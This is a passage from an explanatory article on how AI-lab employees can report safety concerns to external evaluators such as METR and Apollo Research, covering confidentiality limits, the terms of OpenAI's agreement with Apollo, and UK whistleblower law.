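If she tells the evaluator something outside the agreed scope, she has probably breached her confidentiality agreement, even if the evaluator has promised to keep it secret. The scope can exclude the very subject she is concerned about. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, but not about certain subjects, including model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. Balesni and Korbak were worried about architecture. An Anthropic researcher who thought a new design would make a model's reasoning unreadable might have to warn METR about the effect without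 explaining the cause.

Such exceptions make sense because a design that took years to develop can be described in a few pages, and an evaluator that works with several competing labs could accidentally give one lab's secrets to another. Written limits like Anthropic's are at least clear. Korbak had permission to speak to METR, but Greenblatt was at different times a critic of OpenAI, a researcher at another organisation and METR's contractor on an official investigation, so it would be easy to misjudge which role a particular message concerned.

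OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will place a team of six in the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

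This rule guards against publishing one person's misunderstanding as fact. It also means that an employee's word counts for little without documents, so she may have to point the evaluator to evidence that her managers would prefer to keep hidden. All three dismissed researchers criticised the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. Wang had earlier said she feared that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

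British law has a partial solution. If an employer authorises a procedure for reporting concerns to someone outside the company, the Public Interest Disclosure Act treats a report made under it as a report to the employer, which is the easiest kind to protect. A researcher in a lab's London office could use such a procedure to tell an evaluator about a danger without meeting the stricter conditions for going to the press. American legislators could copy this rule without letting employees choose which outsiders to trust, because the lab would still choose the evaluator and set up the procedure. The rule would probably not protect an employee who warned the evaluator outside that procedure, for example in a Signal message.
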